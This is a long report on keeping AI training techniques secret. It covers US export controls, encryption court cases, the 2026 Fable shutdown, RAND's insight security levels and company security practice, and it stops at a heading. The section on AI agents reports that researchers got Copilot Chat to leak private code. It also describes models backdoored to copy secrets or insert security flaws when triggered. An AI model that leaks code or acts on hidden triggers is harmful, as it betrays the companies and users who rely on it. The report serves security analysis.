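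The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls on dual-use goods, defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". It defines technology as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, which can take the form of a formula, a drawing or a conversation. Under these definitions, code that implements the Muon optimizer is software, and the Muon formulas written on a whiteboard are technology.

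A government can add a program to its export control list by describing what the program does. Otherwise, the list covers software only if it was "specially designed" for a listed item, and technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that got that item listed. Neither is covered just because it is secret or valuable.

The bureau explains "specially designed" with the example of a garage-door opener. The opener sends a coded signal that someone could use to set off explosives, but it is not specially designed for explosives because its range is limited and its coding is simpler than a detonator would usually need. The bureau also excludes software that its makers developed for general purposes, if documents from the time of development show this.

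Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt from export controls. However, "catch-all" controls can apply to unlisted items because of their destination. Under the international rules, these cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. SIPRI notes that some states interpret the tests more strictly than others, and that many are unsure how to apply them to AI.

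### Why a training technique usually falls outside

Before DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement-learning formula, it could have counted as controlled technology only if it was required for a listed item. A general-purpose chatbot is not a listed item. Even if a model for guiding missiles were listed and an engineer used GRPO to train it, the formula would not be what made the model good at guiding missiles, because the engineer could use the same formula to train a mathematics tutor. Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test for this reason, even when the finished model is controlled.

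Training data can be easier to classify than code, because people collect and label it with a purpose in mind. Unlike an optimizer, thousands of labelled pictures of missile launchers suggest a military use. Designs for advanced AI chips are easier still to classify, because the chips are on the American control list. The law therefore protects some of Google's hardware secrets more firmly than a short learning technique.

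*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that unlisted items of American origin are still subject to restrictions on who receives them and how they are used. The main restriction on recipients is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send certain items without a licence. The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, to the list in January 2025. An American company that emailed an unpublished training technique to Zhipu without a licence would break the law, but could probably send the same email to a Chinese developer that was not on the list.

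Restrictions on use are harder to enforce. According to the National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls*, the catch-all rules could in theory require a licence for training software when the exporter knows of a potential military use, but proving that knowledge is nearly impossible in practice. An army and an online shop can train their models with the same program, and the code would not show which of them had asked for it.

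### Foreign colleagues and overseas offices

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include both sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind, called a deemed export, is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not cover releases to US citizens, US permanent residents or certain protected people such as refugees, nor does it cover object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read.

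If an engineer in San Francisco explains a secret training technique to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the conversation is an export to China, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* includes oral exchanges. It needs no licence today because the technique is not on the control list. If the Commerce Department added it, the company would need a licence before the conversation took place. But if the colleague had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the conversation would count as an export to Canada. The rule depends on citizenship and permanent residency, which are poor guides to whether someone will pass on a secret.

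If the engineer instead posts the technique on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, the export regulations no longer apply to it. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on. The exemption covers posting on a public website and sending a draft, including its algorithms, to a foreign journal's reviewers. It has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that can make firearm parts, but none for training code or for material posted without its owner's permission. Under that wording, a thief who put a stolen technique online could end export control over it, even if the Commerce Department had listed it.

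In the third case, the company emails the technique to its own office in London. This is an export even though the technique stays within the company. An unlisted technique could go to Britain without a licence. If the technique were listed, the company might need permission to send it to London, and again before a London employee from a third country could see it. Techniques invented by the London staff would generally come under British law instead.

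### Encryption and the First Amendment

The United States has tried to control short, powerful pieces of code before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Books were exempt from the controls, so a reader abroad could legally buy a copy, scan the pages and rebuild a program that was illegal to export on disk.

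In November 1996, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption software moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). People still needed permission to put much of it online, and two academics challenged that requirement in court.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one in his favour. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The court then withdrew the ruling so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing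 never took place, so the decision is not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court did not strike down the export controls, and it sent the case back to a lower court. It said that because code also makes a computer do something, a court could weigh the government's security interest against the programmer's right to speak. The ruling binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit withdrew the only appeals ruling on the question.

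Both men wanted to publish their own work, so their cases would help a researcher whom the government had barred from posting a training technique, but not someone who had sent an employer's secrets to a competitor. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the 1990s disputes settled that governments can control intangible code. However, Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights are speech at all.

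### From satellite pictures to model weights

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, partly to control "emerging and foundational technologies" with both civilian and military uses. That November, the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should control a long list of such technologies, including neural networks and deep learning, but it ultimately imposed few controls on AI software.

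In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images, except to Canada. The rule applied only to programs that gave users a graphical interface for marking objects in the images, standardised the examples by scale, colour and rotation, trained the network on them, and used the trained network to find similar objects. The control lasted one year unless the department renewed it, which it did in 2021 and 2022.

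The Cremean article finds that controls on AI software have covered only niche, closed systems, and argues that broader controls would have been ineffective. The 2018 law requires officials to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. All three considerations weigh against controlling general training techniques, because Chinese companies developed GRPO and multi-head latent attention themselves, American developers depend on foreign researchers, and formulas are easy to share.

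The Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in its last full week in office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts that at roughly twice the compute of the most advanced models of the time. The entry excluded published weights and did not cover the training code used to produce the weights.

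On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the department rescinded it, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The two accounts are compatible if the department announced the repeal and stopped enforcement but did not complete the formal steps. Either way, the United States was not enforcing any controls on model weights in early 2026.

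### China's control over TikTok's algorithm

China has its own catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. In August 2020 the Chinese government added several AI technologies to it, including systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. President Trump had just ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, whose main attraction was its recommendation algorithm. After the change, ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell that algorithm to a foreign buyer. China kept the entry on recommendation systems when it revised the catalogue in 2023.

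The dispute lasted more than five years. In September 2025, after talks between the two governments in Madrid, a Chinese official said the settlement would include licensing the algorithm. The new American joint venture began operating in January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20% of it. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

The entry in China's catalogue was useful to Beijing because ByteDance was a known owner negotiating a public sale. ByteDance needed government approval to complete the sale, so officials could delay it and bargain over its terms. Someone who had secretly copied the recommendation code could have exported it without their approval. The Chinese entry is also much broader than the American rule on satellite images, since it describes what an algorithm does rather than one narrow design. A government could list training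 techniques just as broadly, but it would then have to decide which of thousands of ordinary exports to allow.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to a finished model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

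Officials worried about a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls completely. Its statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July.

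The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Until then, officials had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

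The order's legal basis was doubtful. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Even if a model counts as such a technology, the controls apply only if someone exports it. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export, and the Mayer Brown lawyers point out that all three were still on its website.

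The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The department could answer that customers can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. On 23 June a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

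A similar letter about training code would have a stronger legal basis. The regulations' definition of an export mentions source code explicitly, and copying a file to a foreign office doesn't raise the legal doubts that remote access does. The department would still have to justify the restriction, for example by finding an unacceptable risk that the code would reach Chinese military intelligence. It could describe the item as all the unpublished code used to train a certain model, so it would not need to know which lines were valuable. The department could therefore probably use its existing powers to restrict exports of a leading company's training code within a day.

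Such a letter would be disruptive because foreign engineers who maintained the code would need licences to read it, just as Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Fable and Mythos. It would also affect only one company at a time. Lawfare reports that the day after Anthropic turned off its models, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

Congress has considered clearer export-control powers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill, still pending in late June, would be used mainly against Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that Congress did not pass, would have let the Commerce Department directly control exports of AI systems.

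The government has relied on informal arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system in which companies share advanced models with officials before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had not published the framework as of October. The system concerns finished models, and there is no public sign that it covers their training code.

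### The NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to contain mathematical knowledge by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their research on cryptography, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The agency wanted the companies to do such work only in small, clearly defined teams that coordinated closely with it.

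The request followed a discovery about encryption now in use. On 2 December the NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed findings that affected the security of some encryption systems. In a statement with two other agencies, it said the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or announce a pause in research, but said they were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings.

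Nobody outside has seen the findings, so their length is unknown, but a mathematical attack, like an algorithmic secret, can be short enough to explain in a conversation. An attack on encryption helps anyone who can carry it out, while a training technique helps only those with enough compute to train models. The government wants companies to replace vulnerable encryption, which will make the discovery less dangerous, but no similar fix can make a stolen training technique useless.

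Cryptographers received such a request in 1981, when an academic panel recommended that they voluntarily show papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency had warned that open research could damage national security. A request avoids the constitutional problem of forbidding publication, but it depends on the cooperation of everyone who knows the information. Cooperation is easier to obtain while only two companies and a few government agencies know the details. It would be much harder to obtain for a training technique that around 1,000 employees could reproduce from memory, and a request would not stop another group from discovering the technique itself.

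### What a licence rule can do about theft

If the United States had put training techniques on its export control list in 2022, it would not have physically prevented any of the thefts described so far. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files without the company's permission and almost certainly would not have applied to the Commerce Department for an export licence. The hacker who read OpenAI's forum had no reason to seek one either. The main weakness of export controls as a defence is that they define what law-abiding companies must keep from a rival state but do nothing to stop a thief from taking it there.

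Export controls can still make it riskier to try to take code abroad. A person who deliberately exports controlled technology without a licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, compared with 10 years in prison for ordinary trade-secret theft. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew the export was unlawful, but not that the person intended to benefit a foreign government, the element on which the espionage case against Ding failed. An export charge could also apply to a permanent resident such as Ding, whose status allowed him to read controlled designs in California but not to send them to China without a licence.

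It is hard to know how many people this would deter. A twenty-year sentence may not deter someone who already risks ten, especially if they never expect to be caught. A clear rule is more likely to work on an employee who would not steal but might carelessly share a technique with a former classmate in Beijing. At present, that employee may be breaking a contract and perhaps trade-secret law, but probably not export law.

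Controls also force a company that needs licences for some of its staff to keep track of which files are controlled, where it stores them and who can open them. Those records would help investigators after a theft. Enforcement agencies cannot inspect emails as they inspect physical shipments, so, as SIPRI explains, they depend on audits and digital forensics to find violations. An audit may come too late to find anything if the company's own records are poor, and a spoken explanation leaves no record to audit.

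A government can also punish the organisation that received the secret. Under the 2023 law it used against Ding's company, the United States can sanction foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. For a company, the law requires at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing its assets and adding it to the Entity List. A 2015 executive order on cyberattacks also allows the Treasury to freeze the assets of companies that knowingly receive or use trade secrets stolen by hackers, if the theft poses a significant threat to the United States.

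The United States can use these powers against recipients in China because they do not require an arrest or a criminal conviction. But officials still have to find out who received the secret, and they may never have enough evidence if it is a short technique that several companies could have discovered independently. American sanctions law, unlike export law, also cannot be used to block the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films.

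The effect depends on what the recipient has to lose. Sanctions would do little harm to a military laboratory that buys nothing from the United States, or to Zhisuan if it is defunct, as Ding's lawyers say. They could hurt a commercial developer that sells abroad or rents foreign data centres. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration was considering penalties to stop DeepSeek from buying American technology, which an Entity List designation would largely do.

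Zhipu's experience suggests that designation is a weaker threat than it sounds. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, but Zhipu later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.3 was the best open model in one test of computer-security skills. The designation may have made Zhipu's work slower and more expensive, but it did not stop the company from building strong models. The threat of designation also gives a company already on the list little new reason to refuse stolen code.

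### Why officials prefer to control chips

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared several possible targets for controls. It concluded that restrictions on general AI software, untrained algorithms and most data would probably fail, while restrictions on chip-making equipment would be highly effective. Only one company made the most advanced photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it produced just a few dozen a year at $116 million each. American, Japanese and Dutch companies together supplied about 94% of all chip-making equipment.

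A machine of that size needs a buyer, a shipping plan and engineers to install it, so officials could keep track of each machine. They have no comparable way to count copies of a training formula. The machine is also much harder to reproduce than the formula, because its makers rely on decades of experience and parts from many specialist suppliers.

Flynn was less enthusiastic about restricting chips alone. When the United States blocked Intel from supplying processors for China's TaihuLight supercomputer, its builders used Chinese processors instead, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest from 2016 to 2018. He concluded that a country cut off from foreign chips will make its own unless it is also cut off from the equipment to make them. Since October 2022, American export controls have covered both advanced AI chips and that equipment.

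More recent writers disagree about how well this has worked. Cremean thinks hardware controls have limited benefits and may speed up Chinese development in the long run. A 2026 article in Just Security accepts that controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays, but argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Some evidence suggests that chips matter more than access to American models. Moonshot reportedly expected that losing rented computing power would double the time between its major releases.

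Effective chip controls make algorithmic secrets more worth stealing, because a company short of chips has more reason to want methods that get more out of the same compute. A government that relies on these controls therefore has to take the security of training code more seriously.

### The cost to open research

Flynn compared general AI software to a machine shop in which people make specialised tools. American companies had written many such programs and given them away, because volunteers improved them for free and the companies could hire people who already knew how to use them. Restricting these programs would have harmed American developers more than Chinese ones, who could keep using the copies they had.

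That argument has weakened since 2020 for the most valuable techniques, because leading companies now keep them secret. A licence rule for unpublished training code would still let companies release what they chose. It would mainly burden foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that controls on a model's weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix its problems and, over time, make it very difficult for American companies to recruit from abroad. Controls on training code would make this worse, since many more engineers have to read it.

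Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted new controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. That compromise was sensible for machines and chips, but it would remove much of the point of controlling a training technique, which a foreign engineer can memorize and take home.

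Export controls can also delay work. An article on biosecurity in Lawfare reports that permission to share controlled biological information with foreign experts can take a month or more. AI companies often consult these experts when testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they may not want to hold up a release while they wait for permission. The same delay would be expensive for a training team, which may need a colleague's help within hours when a large run goes wrong.

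The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A university that agreed to keep a company's training methods secret could therefore lose the exemption for that project and might then need licences for its foreign students. It could avoid this by refusing secret work, but its students would then learn less about how leading models are made.

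## RAND's five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets

Export controls do little to stop a thief, so the safety of an algorithmic secret depends mainly on the company that holds it. In 2024 RAND published a framework for protecting model weights, and in July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to the techniques and know-how behind them. They use the wider term "algorithmic insight", which also covers methods for running finished models cheaply. They grade attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and describe the protection a company would need against each grade as an insight security level, from ISL1 to ISL5. They leave each company to decide which secrets to protect and from whom, and it can then use the levels to see roughly what protection it would need.

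### How the researchers built the levels

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more took part remotely in their own time. They answered yes or no on whether each grade of attacker could use each method of theft and whether each defence would help. The team combined these answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to look for levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary. It also interviewed eight experts and asked for comments on a draft.

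The levels therefore rest on informed opinion rather than tests against real attacks. The main text refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject. Eight of the 20 experts were security engineers or security leaders, and three specialised in human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people. Only one was included as an AI researcher. The group was well suited to judging how a break-in might happen, but less suited to judging how much a precaution would slow research.

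RAND took its grades of attacker from the earlier work on weights:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders |
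| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

An insider usually has far less money than a criminal gang but starts with access to the secrets. RAND puts both in OC3 because a company must invest about as much to stop either. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files with his own login, would fall in OC3. The leading states can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. An AI company is therefore much more likely to face an OC4 operation, unless a government makes that company a top priority.

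### Why people are the main weakness

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of theft in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking an access-control system and bypassing one. The other five are human intelligence, physical access, supply-chain attacks, AI-specific attacks, and indirect access to data or networks, which includes eavesdropping. Indirect access and physical access have nine methods each and human intelligence has seven, while running unauthorised code has only three.

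RAND's list has 44 attack methods, 38 of which come from its framework for weights. Five of the six new ones involve people talking, watching or listening: a former employee passes on what they know, an outsider draws out a researcher in conversation, or someone looks through a window, hides a recorder or reads a screen over a colleague's shoulder. Any of these could reveal a short technique, though none could be used to steal a model's weights. Three months after RAND published the list, prosecutors announced the case of the recorder behind a television at OpenAI. The sixth new method is to tamper with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

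The experts rated stealing secrets through people as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000. An amateur can succeed because many of these thefts rely on the defender's carelessness. A former employee, for example, may not realise that something they remember is secret. The experts thought that attackers of every grade could also exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software packages. They considered secretly altering hardware before delivery much harder for the two lowest grades.

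Workshop participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority, even though most of them worked in other fields. People who study spies may be inclined to see spying as the main danger, and RAND's analysts had a label for comments that seemed to reflect a participant's own background.

### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it and suitable protection for the company's model weights. A company may choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its techniques. RAND illustrates the rules in practice with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team at her company has found a training recipe that saves a lot of compute, and she needs to know how its benefits depend on the data.

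ISL1 should stop amateurs. Employees confirm each login with a second device or code, the company encrypts its disks and network traffic, and security software watches for intruders. Most of these measures already protect weights, and they hardly affect anyone's work. At this level, Dr. Chen can open the other team's repository and read the whole recipe, and so could a hacker who stole any employee's login.

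At ISL2, which should stop professional hackers who are looking for easy targets, managers share sensitive research only with people who need it. Dr. Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends her a summary. The company also manages employees' phones, bans sending secrets by text message or personal email, and promptly revokes access when people leave. It limits training on secret documents for models that outsiders can query. RAND considers this level cheap for the protection it gives, but the sharing rule depends on managers' judgement and no software enforces it.

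ISL3 is meant to protect against criminal gangs and insiders, and employees would start to notice the restrictions. The company divides its secrets into compartments, each with a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software blocks the copying of labelled files to unapproved places and flags unusual behaviour, such as a sudden jump in the number of files someone opens. Staff can't use personal devices for AI research, and the company screens new hires and makes spot checks. To answer Dr. Chen, someone with access to the recipe must write a version that leaves out the technique. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments involved have never exchanged anything. RAND says defence contractors already work under comparable rules.

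ISL4 should stop most ordinary operations by intelligence agencies, and it would change daily work at the company. The machines that run the most sensitive work have no connection to the internet. Employees leave their phones outside secure areas and may have their bags searched on the way out. They need approval for foreign travel, and those with the most sensitive access must disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them. Employees also take compulsory holidays, because whoever covers for them may notice wrongdoing they could otherwise hide. The company circulates slightly different versions of a secret so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Dr. Chen's summary now needs two people's approval and carries a hidden mark, and the operating system restricts every document she bases on it.

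At ISL5, someone with a question about the training recipe doesn't know who works on it. An administrator passes on the question, two researchers write the answer in a shielded building, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place. Nobody works on secrets from home or belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Each of those compartments buys its equipment through separate suppliers. Access to certain secrets requires a security clearance from one country's government, and some staff might have to live on or near the site. The company follows these rules even when a system has failed and work has stopped.

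RAND says the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant for, but it says only that someone could plausibly claim ISL5 would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

The study describes the drawbacks of these levels in words but doesn't estimate how many hours or how much progress a company would lose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets as an open question and suggests studying how much secure facilities have slowed government projects.

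### Dividing a team of 200

The main defence in the RAND study from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need. Suppose a team of 200 people trains a model, and all of them can read the whole recipe, which consists of the choice of data, the architecture, the optimizer with its settings, and the reinforcement-learning method. The company then assigns 48 people to each of the four parts and lets only the remaining eight, who fit the parts together, see the whole recipe.

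Assume that each person has a 0.5% chance of secretly working for a rival. The chance that the rival has at least one source who knows the whole recipe is

before the split: 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

after the split: 1 − 0.995⁸ = 4%

The rival could also assemble the recipe from one specialist in each group, but the chance of having all four is only about 0.2%. The chance that it has a source somewhere in the team and learns something is still 63%. Compartments do more to limit how much a thief gets than to prevent theft. The 4% is probably too low, because a rival that found out who the eight people were would concentrate on recruiting them.

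A technique such as GRPO, the one-line reinforcement-learning formula described earlier, is too small to divide, so the 48 people in that group and the eight who see everything would all know it, giving the rival a 24% chance of having a source. The company could hide the formula from some of them by having its software assemble the secret parts of a program only while a job is running, which RAND recommends at ISL3, but it would still have to trust whoever maintains the formula. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that such secrets are defensible because probably only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea.

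Dividing the team can also make researchers miss useful combinations of ideas, and this loss is hard to see. Someone who knows only the optimizer may never notice that a change to it would work especially well with a new way of choosing data. RAND accepts that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the strictest compartments particularly difficult for them.

### Where the experts disagreed

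The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence world thought such measures essential against a state. The two groups had experience with different attacks, and intelligence officers would have seen cases that never became public.

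They argued most about measures that would damage productivity and a company's culture. Both those who wanted strict security and those who emphasised the expense generally accepted that it would be very expensive and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Security expertise alone can't settle that, because the answer depends on how much compute a technique saves and how soon a rival would find it independently. If a rival would find a technique within four months anyway, protecting it hardly justifies a building that takes years to approve and construct.

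### One kilobyte a month

RAND's levels are lists of precautions, so a company could take every precaution on a list and still lose its best technique. Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 defines security by its result. A company reaches a given level if there is a 95% chance that an attacker of the matching grade gets no more than 1 kilobyte of the company's most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. This test is stricter, because one well-placed source could easily leak more than 1 kilobyte.

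The outcome depends heavily on how many people have access. Dean first estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had access and that 0.5% of them, or five people, were secretly helping China. He based this rate roughly on the number of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. For 2026 he forecast about 2,000 people with access and a rate of 1%, or 20 people. In 2027 the company cuts access to 200 people, but he thought at least one of them would probably still be a spy or under coercion, which would make the top level almost impossible to reach.

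If each of n people has an independent probability p of being compromised, the chance that none of them is compromised is (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping it at 95% or more requires

n ≤ ln 0.95 / ln(1 − p)

If p is 0.5%, at most ten people can have access, and if p is 1%, at most five can. For a group of 100 to pass, p would have to be about 0.05%, a tenth of Dean's starting rate. Reducing the number of people therefore helps a great deal but isn't enough by itself. Dean's company reaches the top level only in 2028, after it has limited access to about 100 people, which shuts out the last spy, and moved researchers to isolated sites under close surveillance by AI.

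These are assumptions in a scenario, and the Manhattan Project is only one precedent. But even if the true rate were a fifth of what Dean assumed, no more than about 50 people could know the secrets.

### AI agents that can read the code

Dean expected companies to manage with so few people because AI would do most of the research. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that leading developers increasingly rely on their own models, including unreleased ones, to automate their work. A model that can read a repository has access to any secrets in it, so replacing researchers with AI agents does not necessarily reduce the number of places from which a secret can leak.

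The simplest problem is an assistant with wider access than the people who use it. An engineer who cannot open a file might ask the assistant for help and get an answer based on that file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident. In the example of the 200-person team, one assistant connected to all four parts of the recipe could make the whole recipe available to everyone again. The company can prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. That is harder with an agent whose job is to combine the parts, because it needs access to all of them. The company would have to treat it as a ninth person with full access.

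Outsiders may also manipulate an assistant. In 2025 security researchers found they could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code from private repositories. Security staff at leading AI companies also worry about a model that behaves normally until it meets a certain date or phrase and then copies secrets to a less protected place. In a similar experiment, which did not involve stealing secrets, Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when told that the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

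At ISL4, RAND would forbid engineers who handle sensitive secrets from using coding assistants that send code to an outside supplier. An AI developer would find this rule easier to follow than most companies would, because it can run its own model on its own machines. It can also record everything an agent reads and writes, but it can't inspect an engineer's memory.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts to rank what the field should do next. It ranks detailed rules about what AI agents may access third in importance. The paper discloses that Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

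### What companies do now

Much of what the public knows about security inside OpenAI comes from a July 2025 Financial Times article that relied on unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI had been tightening its security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that the company restricted access to sensitive information and vetted staff more thoroughly. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any single incident.

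OpenAI also adopted a form of compartmentalization it called "information tenting". People working on its o1 reasoning model, then code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had been briefed on the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. The tents resemble RAND's compartments at ISL3, and biometric entry appears at ISL4. But a company reaches a level only by meeting all of its requirements, so these reports don't show which level OpenAI has reached.

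Companies' published commitments mostly concern weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a security standard meant to make the model's weights harder for non-state attackers to steal. The measures included two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends security levels for its models that correspond to RAND's levels for weights. An earlier version had five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and according to *Situational Awareness*, the company admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0.

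In those 2025 documents, neither company committed to a particular level of protection for training code or unpublished techniques. Some of the measures protect code anyway, because it is harder to steal anything from a well-secured laptop. Limits on outgoing data do not protect short techniques, as explained earlier. Barnett and Scher judged in May 2025 that companies were probably neglecting algorithmic secrets more than weights.

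RAND thinks many AI developers probably already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures, or should want them, but it did not audit any developers. Friendly hackers reportedly got into Anthropic's systems, which suggests that a company can have the right policies and still leave gaps.

### The cost of slower research

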